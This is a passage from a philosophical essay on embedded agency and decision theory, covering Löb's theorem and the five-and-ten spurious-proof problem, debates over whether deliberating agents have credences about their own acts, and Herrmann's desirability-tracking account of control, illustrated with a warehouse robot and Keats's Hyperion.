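The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove that a proof of some statement would guarantee its truth, then the system can prove the statement itself. With $\Box Q$ for "$Q$ is provable", the theorem is

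$$\Box(\Box Q\rightarrow Q)\rightarrow\Box Q$$

According to Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if $Q$ is provable, then $Q$ is true" only when it can also prove $Q$. This is surprising because the implication sounds like something a reliable system should accept for every statement.

Now let $Q$ be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". The second half sounds false, but the agent can prove $Q$ as follows:

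1. Suppose that $Q$ is provable. The agent searches for long enough to find a proof.
2. In $Q$, the five yields 5 and the ten yields 0. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five.
3. The universe program then outputs 5, so the first half of $Q$ is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten. In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of $Q$ is also true.
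5. So if $Q$ is provable, $Q$ is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only logic and the code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry them out itself. It therefore proves "if $Q$ is provable, then $Q$ is true".
7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves $Q$.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would yield nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets a million dollars" is true for the same reason. The agent has made no logical mistake, so thinking for longer wouldn't help, and since it never takes the $10, it won't learn otherwise from experience.

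The derivation assumes that the agent knows both programs exactly, that its formal system is strong enough for Löb's theorem to apply, and that its search is long enough to reach the spurious proof. It also assumes that the agent reads "if I take the ten, I get 0" as the "if … then" of standard logic. A person who wonders what would happen if they took the ten wants to know what they would get, and the fact that they won't take it doesn't answer that. A logic in which false conditions don't imply everything would block step 4, but its designers would still have to specify which statements about actions the agent doesn't take are true.

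The program is also lopsided, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because it stops searching and acts only if it finds a proof that favours the five. They therefore consider an agent that searches for a proof favouring either bill, shortest first, and takes the bill that the first proof favours. In the simple universe, this agent takes the ten, because a very short proof shows that each bill yields its face value. If the universe program instead reaches the same results through a long and complicated calculation, the proof that favours the ten has to include that calculation. But the spurious proof that favours the five can skip the part about the ten by relying on the agent's own behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the shortest proof will then be spurious.

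People don't seem to have this problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows they will take the ten and wonders what would happen if they took the five. They might conclude something absurd, such as that they would have to be blind, but this does no harm because they still take the better bill. The program's absurd belief is about the ten, so it takes the five.

The ten is on the program's list of options, and nothing physically prevents the program from taking it. The program would take the ten if its search found nothing. It fails because it misjudges an option it doesn't take. An embedded agent therefore needs both a correct list of options and a way to evaluate the ones it will reject.

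### Keeping the agent unsure of its choice

No agent can be sure that its hardware will work, but Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this uncertainty often doesn't solve the problem. An agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can often construct the same spurious proof within that 95%. Uncertainty can also lead the agent to give an act a probability above 0 for the wrong reason. They describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because it would then be insane. Similarly, the warehouse robot might believe that it would lift only if a fault made its arm jerk, breaking nine crates in ten. It would then value lifting at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17 and wait, although a lift by a working arm is worth 4.

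Another repair adds an overriding rule that if the agent proves it will not take some act, it takes that act at once. If the formal system proved that the agent won't take the ten, the agent would take it, and the proved statement would be false. So if the system never proves anything false, the agent can never find such a proof.

This also blocks the spurious proof. The universe's code shows that taking the ten yields 10, while $Q$ implies that it yields 0, so both can be true only if the agent doesn't take the ten. A proof of $Q$ could therefore be extended in a few steps to a proof that the agent won't take the ten, which would make the agent take it. Step 2 of the derivation now fails, and the agent takes the ten, as it should.

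The agent must look for proofs about its own choice before it compares the bills, and this first search must be long enough to include the extra steps. If the universe program is very hard to predict, proving that taking the ten yields 10 might take more steps than the search allows, in which case the argument no longer rules out a spurious proof. The rule is also dangerous if the agent reasons badly, because a robot that wrongly "proved" it would never hit its own power switch would then hit it.

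The rule works by limiting what the agent can know about itself. An engineer who trusts the formal system can predict that the agent will take the ten, but the agent can't prove this, because a proof would make it take the five. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who hears a machine's predictions of his actions and tries to falsify them. Either the machine is wrong about Bob or he fails to defy it. The essay adds that Bob could himself be the machine, if he were good at predicting his own acts and inclined to do the opposite. The rule gives the agent the same inclination, and the agent avoids the conflict only because it never predicts its own action.

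A third repair, called epsilon-exploration, makes the agent take every act with some small probability. If the robot picks one of its three commands at random 1% of the time, each command has a probability of at least 1/300. Its credence that it will lift is then never 0, and over 30,000 crates it will see the results of about 100 random lifts, even if it would otherwise always wait.

According to Demski and Garrabrant, exploration works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. They suggest a rule like the one about proofs, in which the agent does something else whenever it is too sure of what it will do. The agent also needs many similar occasions to learn from. Exploration works better for crates than for the power switch, because a robot that cuts its own power might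 not be running afterwards to learn from the result.

The more basic objection is that an act may have different results when the agent takes it at random than when it takes it deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant's example is an agent applying to be a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's code and wants a guard who wouldn't steal. Suppose the job is worth 50 to the agent, stealing would add 100, and the interviewer hires anyone whose chance of stealing is below 1%. An agent that steals only as a random experiment, once in a thousand times, gets the job and records that working honestly yields 50 and stealing yields 150. If it therefore decides to steal whenever it can, the interviewer will see this in its code and not hire it, so it will get nothing. The recorded payoff for stealing was accurate only while the agent was unlikely to steal.

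This objection matters where something in the environment responds to how the agent chooses, such as a predictor or a copy of the agent. A crate is equally likely to break whether the robot lifts it on a whim or after careful thought, so exploration works well for the robot's ordinary work. But exploration and the rule about proofs can only stop the agent from misjudging acts on a list it already has. They can't determine which acts belong on that list.

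### Betting on one's own choice

These repairs prevent the agent from becoming certain of its choice. Some philosophers go further and argue that an agent shouldn't have any credences about its present options while it is deliberating. If they are right, $P(\text{lift})$ has no value while the robot deliberates, so it isn't 0. Wolfgang Spohn defended this view in 1977, and Isaac Levi gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wlodek Rabinowicz, James Joyce and Alan Hájek reject it.

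Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility, meaning that its firm beliefs don't rule the option out. The strong thesis is that the agent should have no credence in any particular option. The weak thesis permits a credence of 0, because a proposition can have probability 0 without being impossible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, for example, the share of heads could fail to settle at one half, even though the probability of that is 0.

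Levi's argument starts from the idea that credences are betting rates. On this view, an agent has a credence of 0.7 in rain if 70 cents is its fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains. Suppose someone offers the warehouse robot a bet that costs $p$ and pays 1 if it lifts. It now has four options:

| | Take the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | $5-p$ | 4 |
| Wait | $-p$ | 0 |

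Whenever $p$ is less than 1, the best option is to take the bet and lift. The robot should therefore pay any price up to 1 for the bet, and if its credence is its betting rate, it must be certain that it will lift. By the weak thesis, waiting is then no longer an option, so the robot has only one option left and nothing to compare it with by expected utility.

Spohn instead concludes from similar bets that an agent has no betting rate for its own acts. Without a bet, lifting is worth 4 to the robot and waiting is worth 0. The robot can win a bet on waiting simply by waiting, so it should accept one if the net gain is more than 4. It would pay 95 for a bet that returns 100, since the gain is 5, but not 1 for a bet that returns 4, since the gain is 3. Judged by these betting rates, the robot seems to think that waiting is both at least 95% likely and less than 25% likely. Whether it bets depends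 only on the size of the gain, so no single rate measures its credence that it will wait.

The usual reply is that bets are a bad way to measure credences about things the bettor controls. As Herrmann reports, Rabinowicz argued that offering a bet changes the credence it is meant to measure. Before the offer, the robot may think it unlikely that it will wait, but an offer of 95 for 100 gives it a good reason to wait. Hájek gives an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that doesn't involve a choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying. Joyce adds that Levi's bets at most reveal what the agent believes after it has decided, and nobody disputes that it can know by then what it will do.

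This reply seems right, especially for an embedded agent, since the offer of a bet is another event in the world that affects what it does. Rabinowicz also shows that a slightly stronger form of Spohn's argument would rule out credences about any of an agent's future acts, since a large enough bet on next week's choice would affect that choice too. Defenders of the view generally accept such credences.

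Despite his slogan, Levi doesn't claim that credences about one's own options are incoherent, and he says that his argument assumes credences are betting rates. Liu and Price therefore consider much of the dispute a matter of terminology. In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018), they argue that Levi's thesis holds if credences are betting rates but fails under a trivial extension of the betting model. They think Joyce disagrees with Levi mainly because the two use words such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief" differently.

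### Whether such credences do any work

Levi's remaining objection is that an agent's credences about its own options would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Spohn likewise argued that an agent chooses the act it likes most, however probable that act is. Both are right about Savage's theory, in which lifting is worth 4 whether the robot's credence that it will lift is 0.9 or 0.1.

Hájek replies that Jeffrey's theory needs these credences, because its conditional credences have the probability of the act in the denominator. But as Herrmann points out, this role is modest, since the credence in the act affects the calculation only when it is 0. If the robot has a credence of 0.5 that it will lift and 0.475 that it will lift a sturdy crate, the ratio is 0.95. If the credences are 0.1 and 0.095, the ratio is still 0.95, and lifting is worth 8.5 in both cases.

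Skyrms's theory of deliberation uses these credences to reach a decision. His agent starts out undecided and repeatedly raises its credence in any act that is better than its present mixture of inclinations. If the robot is equally inclined to lift and to wait, the mixture is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. Lifting is worth 4, so the robot might raise its credence in lifting to 0.7. The mixture is then worth 2.8, still less than 4, and the process continues until the robot is nearly certain that it will lift. Comparing 4 with 0 directly would give the same answer here, but the process is more useful when the value of an act depends on how likely the agent is to take it. Skyrms also uses it to derive several of game theory's solutions from the expected-utility rule.

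Joyce concedes that credences about one's own acts don't justify choosing one act over another, but he thinks agents need them to regard their acts as under their control. To regard lifting as under its control, an agent must believe that deciding to lift would cause it to lift. This belief requires credences about its decisions, and Joyce argues that the agent can't have those without also having credences about its acts. Rabinowicz mentions a more practical use for credences about acts, which is that an agent can save effort by spending less time on options it thinks it is unlikely to choose.

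A stronger reply, at least for embedded agents, is that an agent with no such credences would also have none about events it knows to be connected with its acts. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can have no credence that he will go to Iraq, he can have none that his wife will be worried. An embedded agent's acts are connected with much of what it needs to predict. Suppose the robot is certain that its battery will fall below half charge if and only if it lifts. While it deliberates about lifting, it could have no credence about whether the charge will fall that low. That might not matter if it deliberated only briefly, but a robot that is always planning its next movement could never predict its charge.

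The robot might also see a camera image of a machine in front of a crate and estimate from the machine's program that the machine is 70% likely to lift the crate. If the robot then recognised itself in the image, the strong thesis would require it to abandon the estimate, although it had learned nothing that made lifting more or less likely. Hájek describes a similar case and notes that supporters of the thesis can accept such consequences. But accepting them conflicts with Herrmann's richness requirement, because the robot would then treat itself differently from other machines.

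### Being certain and being able

Levi's deeper worry, which doesn't depend on bets, is about principles of choice, which are supposed to exclude some of an agent's options. Suppose the agent is certain that it will choose rationally and has worked out that lifting is the only rational choice. It is then certain that it won't wait, so by the weak thesis waiting isn't an option, and the principle has nothing left to exclude.

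Hájek replies that a rational agent needn't be certain of its own rationality. Even if it is, it may need time to find out which option is best, and until then several are possible. He adds that if Levi meant an agent that sees the best option instantly, it would be rationality that crowds out deliberation. These replies help only while the agent is still thinking. Herrmann, citing the philosopher Frederic Schick, adds that any agent that knows the rule by which it will choose has the same problem, even if it doesn't consider itself rational.

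Joyce and Hájek therefore deny that certainty removes an option. Hájek writes that someone who is certain they will choose the red wine is still able to choose the white. On Joyce's view, lifting is out of the question if the robot knows that someone has removed its arm. But if the robot is certain that it won't lift only because it has decided to wait, lifting remains a practical possibility, meaning that the robot must still consider it when deciding. By changing its mind, the robot would destroy its evidence that it will wait and create evidence that it will lift. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce even says that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions.

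Herrmann objects that this gives the agent an ability that isn't in its own picture of the world. If the robot is certain that it will wait, it is also certain that it won't change its mind. Giving it the ability to change its mind anyway violates his austerity requirement, which excludes whatever the agent considers impossible. It also fits badly with the expected-utility rule, since possibilities with probability 0 add nothing to an expected value, and Jeffrey's theory leaves their desirability undefined.

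Hájek's claim about ability is nevertheless plausible. On Schwarz's definition, the robot can lift if some possible change in its beliefs and desires would lead it to decide to lift, and this can be true even if the robot is certain it will wait. Ability in this sense is enough to justify criticising an agent. The program that takes five dollars could have taken ten, and it would be strange to excuse it because it correctly predicted its own mistake. But ability doesn't give an agent a value for an act it has ruled out, and the five-and-ten program evaluates taking the ten wrongly even though it is able to take it.

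Herrmann agrees with Levi that once an agent has taken in everything relevant to its choice, it is certain what it will do and has nothing left to decide, but he also agrees with Levi's critics that before then it has ordinary credences about its acts. Deliberation is the process in which these credences shift towards the better acts as the agent learns more, and he bases his account of control on that shift. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.6 that it will lift, and is about to tilt the crate. If the crate creaks, waiting becomes more desirable than lifting, and the robot's credence that it will wait rises. Both acts are open until the robot has the result of the tilt.

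He accepts that this is a weak kind of agency, because at no moment has the agent settled on one act while still believing it could take another. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Vavova argues that Hájek dismisses the tension between predicting and deciding too quickly and overlooks a deep puzzle that every agent faces. Herrmann discusses Vavova's example of a runner who is deciding whether to run a marathon but has evidence that she might back out even if she decides to do it. If the runner ignores the evidence, she is irrational, but if she simply accepts it, she seems to treat her own effort as something that happens to her. Herrmann takes the example to show only that the runner's control is partial, since deciding to run makes it more likely, but not certain, that she will.

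His position doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. His agents are perfect reasoners, so one that knew its program and all its inputs would be certain of its choice from the start. Its credences would never shift, so on his account it would never deliberate. A limited agent could still be unsure what its program will do, and its credences could shift as it worked through the calculation. But the program in the five-and-ten problem also works out its choice step by step, and in doing so it finds a reason to take the five.

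## Deriving control from the agent's own beliefs

Herrmann uses the shift in an agent's credences during deliberation as a test for control. An agent regards a partition as under its control if its credences in the members follow their desirability as it learns, which he calls desirability tracking. The warehouse robot's credences about lifting and waiting would pass the test, because a creak from the crate moves them towards the better act. Its credences about whether the crate is sturdy would fail, because learning that a sturdy crate would be especially useful today wouldn't make the robot any more confident that the crate is sturdy.

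The test uses only the agent's credences and desirabilities, so nobody has to supply a list of options. It can also settle cases that the designers' list leaves out. For example, the robot's casing warms up as the robot plans, though no command refers to the warming. Suppose the robot learns that its battery is too cold to work well. If it expects to plan for longer as a result, its credence that the casing will be warmer rises along with the desirability of a warmer casing, and the warming is under its control. If it expects to plan for as long as before, the warming is only a side effect.

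### Facts and the learning of facts

Herrmann's main example comes from *Hyperion*, an unfinished poem by John Keats. The titan Hyperion must decide whether to fight the young god Apollo for control of the sun. Apollo's sister Artemis may join Apollo's side, and Hyperion wants to fight only if she stays out. He can ask Phoebe, the goddess of prophecy, who never lies but may not answer.

Suppose Hyperion's credence that Artemis will join is 0.4, and he thinks Phoebe is equally likely to answer or stay silent, whether or not Artemis will join. Fighting only Apollo is worth 10 to him, fighting both gods −10, and not fighting 0. If Phoebe stays silent, the expected value of fighting is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2. He therefore fights unless he learns that Artemis will join.

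| | Credence | What Hyperion does | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artemis joins, Phoebe answers | 0.2 | Doesn't fight | 0 |
| Artemis joins, Phoebe is silent | 0.2 | Fights | −10 |
| Artemis stays out, Phoebe answers | 0.3 | Fights | 10 |
| Artemis stays out, Phoebe is silent | 0.3 | Fights | 10 |

The test relies on the difference between a fact $E$ and the event of learning it, which Herrmann writes $L(E)$. Hyperion's credence that he won't fight is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 given that Artemis joins, because he finds out only half the time, but it is 1 given that he *learns* that she joins. In this model agents learn only truths, so $L(E)$ implies $E$, but many facts are true without the agent learning them.

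The strong version of the test is for complete control. A partition passes if, for each member $A_n$, the agent might learn some $E_n$ such that

$$Des(A_n\mid E_n)>Des(A_m\mid E_n)\ \text{ for every other member }A_m$$

$$P(A_n\mid L(E_n))=1$$

In words, the agent might learn something that would make $A_n$ the best member and also make the agent certain of $A_n$. A further clause requires that the agent cannot learn anything that makes a member best without also making the agent certain of it. Strictly, the conditions should cover sequences of things the agent might learn, but one piece of evidence is enough for Hyperion.

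"Hyperion doesn't fight" meets both conditions if $E_n$ is "Artemis joins". Given that Artemis joins, not fighting is worth 0 and fighting is worth −10, and once Hyperion learns that she joins, he is certain not to fight.

Herrmann uses the empty piece of evidence, $\top$, for "Hyperion fights". This is a proposition that is true in every possible world, so learning only $\top$ amounts to learning nothing. Hyperion fights by default, so he is certain to fight if Phoebe is silent. "Artemis stays out" wouldn't work as the evidence, because Hyperion always fights when she stays out, whether or not Phoebe tells him. He therefore considers "Artemis stays out and Hyperion doesn't fight" impossible, and Jeffrey's theory gives impossible propositions no desirability, which would leave nothing to compare fighting with. On the empty evidence, fighting has a desirability of (0.2 × (−10) + 0.6 × 10)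 ÷ 0.8 = 5, compared with 0 for not fighting, so the partition passes.

Artemis's own choice fails the test for being under Hyperion's control. He wants her to stay out, but if Phoebe is silent, his credence that she will stay out remains 0.6, and nothing he can hear from Phoebe would make her joining the better outcome. He might have a reason to want her to join, for instance if she had quarrelled with Apollo and would turn on him in battle. The quarrel might even make her more likely to join. But her decision depends on the quarrel, not on whether Hyperion has heard about it. His credence that she joins is the same whether he conditions on the quarrel or on learning of it, so her choice still isn't under his control.

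### Trying

Jeffrey used the term "probabilistic acts" for the gambles he allowed as options, and he modelled them on his account of learning from an unclear glimpse. Trying is a simple case. When a probabilistic act changes the probabilities of just two propositions, one good and one bad, he described the agent as trying to make the good one true. If the attempt would bring the good proposition's probability very close to 1, we may say that the agent believes it can make that proposition true.

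Herrmann's weak condition adapts the test to trying. Learning $E_n$ no longer has to make the best member certain, but it must raise its probability above what the fact alone would give it:

$$P(A_n\mid L(E_n))>P(A_n\mid E_n)$$

The comparison is with $P(A_n\mid E_n)$ because the fact may affect the outcome by itself. If Artemis's arrival would block the roads out of the palace, Hyperion might be less likely to avoid a fight when she comes, however hard he tried. The comparison tests whether knowing about her arrival improves his chances of avoiding the fight.

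Suppose that, 10% of the time, Hyperion does the opposite of what he decides. His credence that he won't fight, given that Artemis joins, is still 0.5, the average of 0.9 when he knows she joins and 0.1 when he doesn't. Given that he learns she joins, it is 0.9. Not fighting therefore fails the strong condition but satisfies the weak inequality. Fighting also satisfies the weak inequality on the empty evidence, because his overall credence that he will fight is 0.74, and it rises to 0.9 if Phoebe is silent.

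The clause against counterexamples is too strict, because it forbids evidence that makes a member best without raising its probability above the baseline. If Phoebe tells Hyperion that Artemis will stay out, fighting is best, and his credence that he will fight is 0.9. But the baseline, his credence given only that Artemis stays out, is also 0.9, since he would have fought without being told. The problem disappears if Phoebe speaks only when Artemis is going to join, because Hyperion can then never learn that she will stay out. A more general solution would be to forbid only evidence that makes a member best while lowering its probability relative to the baseline, since news that confirms what Hyperion would have done anyway is no sign that he lacks control.

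The two conditions also bear on whether options are decisions or outward acts. If Hyperion's slips all happen after he decides, "Hyperion decides to fight" and "Hyperion decides not to fight" meet the strong condition, while fighting and not fighting meet only the repaired weak one. Both partitions can be correct lists of options, because he has complete control over the decisions and partial control over the acts. If he suspects that a hidden device might interfere with his decisions, his control over them is also partial.

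### Side effects and larger partitions

Jeffrey's rule for learning from a glimpse assumes that the glimpse changes other credences only through the credences about colour. If someone thinks that a green cloth would probably be linen, they should still think so after a glimpse that makes green more likely. A matching requirement for trying would be that the agent's attempt affects other things only through the partition it is trying to influence. Herrmann shows that this can't hold for every proposition, since learning $E$ also changes the agent's credence that it has learned $E$. One alternative is to exempt propositions about the agent's own beliefs. Another is to hold the desirabilities fixed instead:

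$$Des(A_n\mid E_n)=Des(A_n\mid L(E_n))$$

If a partition meets both the weak condition and this equation, he calls it "surgically" weakly tracking, because the agent improves its prospects only by shifting probabilities across that partition.

Information often has other uses. If learning that Artemis was coming would also help Hyperion choose a hiding place, not fighting would be worth more when he knew than when he didn't, and the equation would not hold. Replacing "=" with "≤" would allow such benefits while still ruling out cases where learning makes an option worth less. Herrmann treats these requirements as descriptions of different situations and insists on none of them, so an agent can fail the surgical test and still have control.

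The surgical test can also fail when the information has no other use. In the original example without slips, Phoebe's answers help Hyperion only with the choice whether to fight. Fighting has a desirability of 5 on the empty evidence but only 2 once Phoebe has been silent, so the equation doesn't hold. The 5 is higher because it includes cases in which Phoebe announces that Artemis will stay out, and leaves out those in which her warning stops Hyperion from fighting.

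When a set has three or more members, raising the probability of the best one can do harm. Suppose Hyperion can also surrender and, given his evidence, fighting is worth 10, retreating 0 and surrendering −100.

| | Fight (10) | Retreat (0) | Surrender (−100) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given the fact alone | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −6 |
| Given that he learns it | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −25 |

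Learning makes the best member more likely, but it also makes surrender more likely, so Hyperion ends up worse off. Herrmann therefore also requires that learning make no other member more probable than it is given the fact alone. This guarantees an improvement but excludes some reasonable cases. If learning moved the probabilities from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, the expected value would rise from −26 to 1. Hyperion would still fail the test because retreating became slightly more likely, even though all of the shifted probability came from surrender.

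### Improving things without knowing how

An agent may believe that it makes things better for itself without being able to identify the partition it influences. Herrmann compares this to a person who trusts an experience to teach them something but can't describe the evidence it will provide. His condition for such cases, which he calls blackbox desirability promoting, is that for everything the agent might learn,

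$$Des(L(E))>Des(E)$$

For example, "Artemis joins" is worth −5 to Hyperion, because half the time he fights her without knowing she has joined. But "Hyperion learns that Artemis joins" is worth 0, because he then stays out of the fight.

Herrmann writes that his other conditions all imply this one, but in Hyperion's case the empty evidence is an exception. Before Hyperion asks Phoebe, his prospects are worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10) + 0.6 × 10 = 4. If she stays silent, they fall to 2, because he has lost the chance of a useful warning. So $Des(L(\top))$ is less than $Des(\top)$, although the partition passes the strong test. It would be better to compare his average prospects with and without Phoebe. Without her, he would always fight, which is worth 2, and the chance of an answer raises this to 4.

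The empty evidence causes a more serious difficulty when the default is not to fight. Suppose fighting both gods is worth −20 instead of −10. If Phoebe is silent, fighting is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so Hyperion fights only if he learns that Artemis will stay out. He has as much control as before. But because he fights only after learning that Artemis will stay out, "Hyperion fights" has a desirability of 10, compared with 0 for "Hyperion doesn't fight". Fighting is therefore the better member on the empty evidence, but he is certain not to fight if he learns nothing, so the strong test wrongly implies that he lacks control.

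This is the same feature of Jeffrey's theory that led the warehouse robot to treat lifting as evidence that the crate was sturdy. One could avoid the mistake by comparing the acts after the agent has learned something, using $Des(A_n\mid L(E_n))$ in place of $Des(A_n\mid E_n)$. Fighting would then be worth −2 after Phoebe's silence, provided that Hyperion sometimes slips and the clause against counterexamples is repaired as described above. If he never slips, he never fights after a silence, so Jeffrey's theory leaves the value of fighting there undefined. The remedy therefore fails for an agent with complete control, which is the case the strong test was designed for.

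### Control as a feature of uncertainty

In any single possible world, Hyperion either fights or doesn't. Nothing in that world corresponds to an act he could have performed but didn't. Herrmann accepts this and locates control in how an agent spreads its credences over many worlds. Hyperion has control because he believes that he stays out of the fight in the worlds where he gets the warning.

Herrmann models his account on a view of chance that Skyrms developed from the work of the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose someone's credences about a series of coin tosses depend only on the number of heads, not their order. De Finetti proved that this person will reason as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias. He concluded that the bias need not be a further fact about the world, since the pattern in the person's credences is enough to explain this reasoning. Herrmann likewise considers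 a basic power to choose unnecessary, and including one would break his austerity requirement.

On this view, control depends on the agent having something left to learn. Suppose the robot knows that lifting has an expected utility of 4 and waiting has an expected utility of 0, and it expects no further information. It then has only one option by Herrmann's test, although an ordinary decision table lists two. His account therefore applies to an agent that is still deliberating, and can't determine which options belong in a decision table drawn up after all the evidence is in.

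Ties have a similarly odd result. Suppose the robot can recharge at either of two identical stations, and nothing it could learn would favor either one. It may control whether it recharges, but by Herrmann's test it doesn't control which station it uses. Herrmann accepts this kind of conclusion because deliberation can't settle a choice between equally good acts. He treats whatever breaks the tie as part of the outside world and suggests merging the tied acts into one. This is reasonable if control means influence through deliberation. It works less well if control means ability, because the robot can drive to either station and would go to the left one if it had the slightest reason to.

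### Whose option is it?

Passing the strong test may not be enough for control. Suppose Hyperion has a servant at the palace gate who hears whatever Phoebe tells Hyperion and does whatever is best for Hyperion. The gate should be shut if Artemis is coming and open otherwise. Hyperion is certain that the servant will shut it if Phoebe gives a warning and leave it open if she doesn't. "The gate is shut" and "the gate is open" then pass the test for Hyperion, for the same reasons that not fighting and fighting pass it.

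If the servant gets the news from Hyperion and carries out his wishes, we would naturally say that Hyperion controls the gate, just as he controls his arm even though it moves only because other parts of his body pass on a signal. But suppose the servant overhears Phoebe and wants what is best for Hyperion. The servant would then shut the gate even if Hyperion had missed the warning or had given no thought to the gate, so shutting it is the servant's option, and Hyperion only benefits from it. If Hyperion is sure that he and the servant will hear the same things, his credences and desirabilities can be the same in both cases, so no test that uses only credences and desirabilities can distinguish the cases.

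Herrmann leaves open whether desirability tracking is sufficient for control, although he later treats it as if it were. He compares tracking to reflection, the principle that an agent's present credence in something equals the average of the credences it expects to have later. An agent that violates reflection can't think that it will respond rationally to new evidence, but an agent may satisfy reflection by accident. Herrmann also grants that the blackbox condition isn't sufficient, because someone who enjoys knowing the truth could meet it without influencing anything.

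The test is necessary only for agents that regard themselves as rational, as Herrmann assumes his agents do. A smoker might expect to keep smoking even if a doctor told her that her next cigarette would probably kill her. Her credence in smoking doesn't follow its desirability, so the partition fails the test. That result may be right if her addiction is overpowering. But if she expects to smoke out of stubbornness, many people would say that she could stop and is choosing badly.

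Herrmann considers two ways to strengthen the account. One comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that a person's present choice is, for that person, irrelevant to any past event. This suggests an extra condition, that the agent's credences in its acts are independent of everything in the past. Herrmann thinks this is far too restrictive, and Hyperion's case supports him. If Artemis has already decided whether to join, Hyperion's credence that she decided to join is 0.4, but his credence conditional on his fighting is only 0.25, because he would probably have stayed out if he had been warned. His act is evidence about her past decision because he responds to information about it. Under Ramsey's condition, almost no agent that acts on news about the past would have control. The condition also wouldn't help with the servant, since the gate shuts in the future.

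The other way is to replace conditional credences with causal ones. A causal probability, written $P(A\backslash B)$, measures how likely $A$ would be if $B$ were brought about, leaving aside what $B$ would merely be evidence for. This would exclude the servant who overhears Phoebe, because Hyperion's own learning makes no difference to the gate. It would still include the servant who gets the news from Hyperion, even one who ignored his decisions and considered only his interests. Joyce's condition for control is stricter on this point. With $d_A$ for the proposition that the agent's deliberation ends in a decision to do $A$, he requires

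$$P(A\backslash d_A)=1$$

The servant who ignores Hyperion's decisions would fail this requirement. But to apply it, someone must first specify which events count as the agent's decisions, and the main attraction of Herrmann's approach is that it avoids such stipulations.

Herrmann prefers to define causal probability by imaging, as Joyce does. To suppose that Hyperion learns something, imaging moves the credence in each world where he doesn't learn it to the most similar worlds where he does. It applies only to suppositions with a credence above 0, so Herrmann regards it as compatible with austerity. But it requires a judgement about which worlds are most similar, and the agent's credences and desirabilities don't supply one. Herrmann leaves open whether the desirabilities in his conditions should become causal too. The case in which Hyperion stays out of the fight by default is a reason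 to make them causal.

### Learning what one controls

Herrmann doesn't describe how his ideal reasoners, which he compares to Keats's gods, would acquire the right credences. But he counts calculation as a kind of learning if the agent considers more than one result possible before it finishes, so his account has some application to limited agents. For example, while Hyperion is still working out whether his army is large enough, he can be unsure whether he will fight, even if Phoebe has nothing to tell him.

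In principle, an agent could learn what it controls from its own record. Suppose Hyperion remembers 100 similar challenges. The enemy had an ally in 40 of them, and he found out beforehand in 20 of those. If he stayed out of the fight in all 20 and fought in the 20 where he didn't find out, the frequencies match the credences of 1 and 0.5 in the original example. He can then conclude, without having assumed it, that he controls whether he fights. The record would mislead him, though, if he had consulted Phoebe only when he already felt reluctant to fight. His reluctance might then explain both why he knew about the ally and why he stayed out.

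To build up such a record, the agent must already respond to evidence. Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that agents have to acquire this kind of control by learning. His example is the Projective Simulation model, a computer program that links inputs to outputs through a network of probabilistic connections. In a simple game, an attacker shows the program an arrow and then moves left or right, and the program has to move the same way to block the attack. At first it has no information about what the arrows mean, so it moves each way with probability 0.5. Whenever it blocks an attack, the connection it used becomes stronger.

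In the basic version, each connection starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 with every success. Given an arrow, the program chooses each move with probability equal to that move's share of the arrow's total weight. If the program forgets nothing, after eight successful responses to the same arrow it makes the correct move with probability 9/10.

Räz doesn't count the program's first moves as actions, because they result from chance and from the structure and starting probabilities its designers chose. Its later moves are rudimentary actions because they depend on probabilities that it acquired through its own successes. In his view, a program whose designers wired in the correct responses has no control, even though it blocks every attack, and neither does one that always moves at random. If the arrows change their meaning, as they do after 250 rounds in one version of the game, the wired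 program would get every move wrong, whereas one that learns can recover. Programs that gradually forget old lessons recover faster, but they succeed less often while the arrows' meaning stays the same.

Räz is concerned with having control, and Herrmann with believing that one has it, so an agent can have either without the other. The trained program has no beliefs about its own moves, so it can't pass Herrmann's test. A newly created copy of Hyperion, with all his credences, would pass it without having learned anything. Räz's requirement that control be learned seems too strong for deciding which options an agent has. If engineers copied a trained program onto a new machine, the copy would respond to arrows exactly as well as the original, and it would be strange to say that only the original could choose where to move. How an agent came by its abilities may matter more for whether its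 designers share responsibility for what it does. In any case, learning in the basic model changes only how likely each move is. The designers still list the moves, and Räz acknowledges that the model's structure is up to them.

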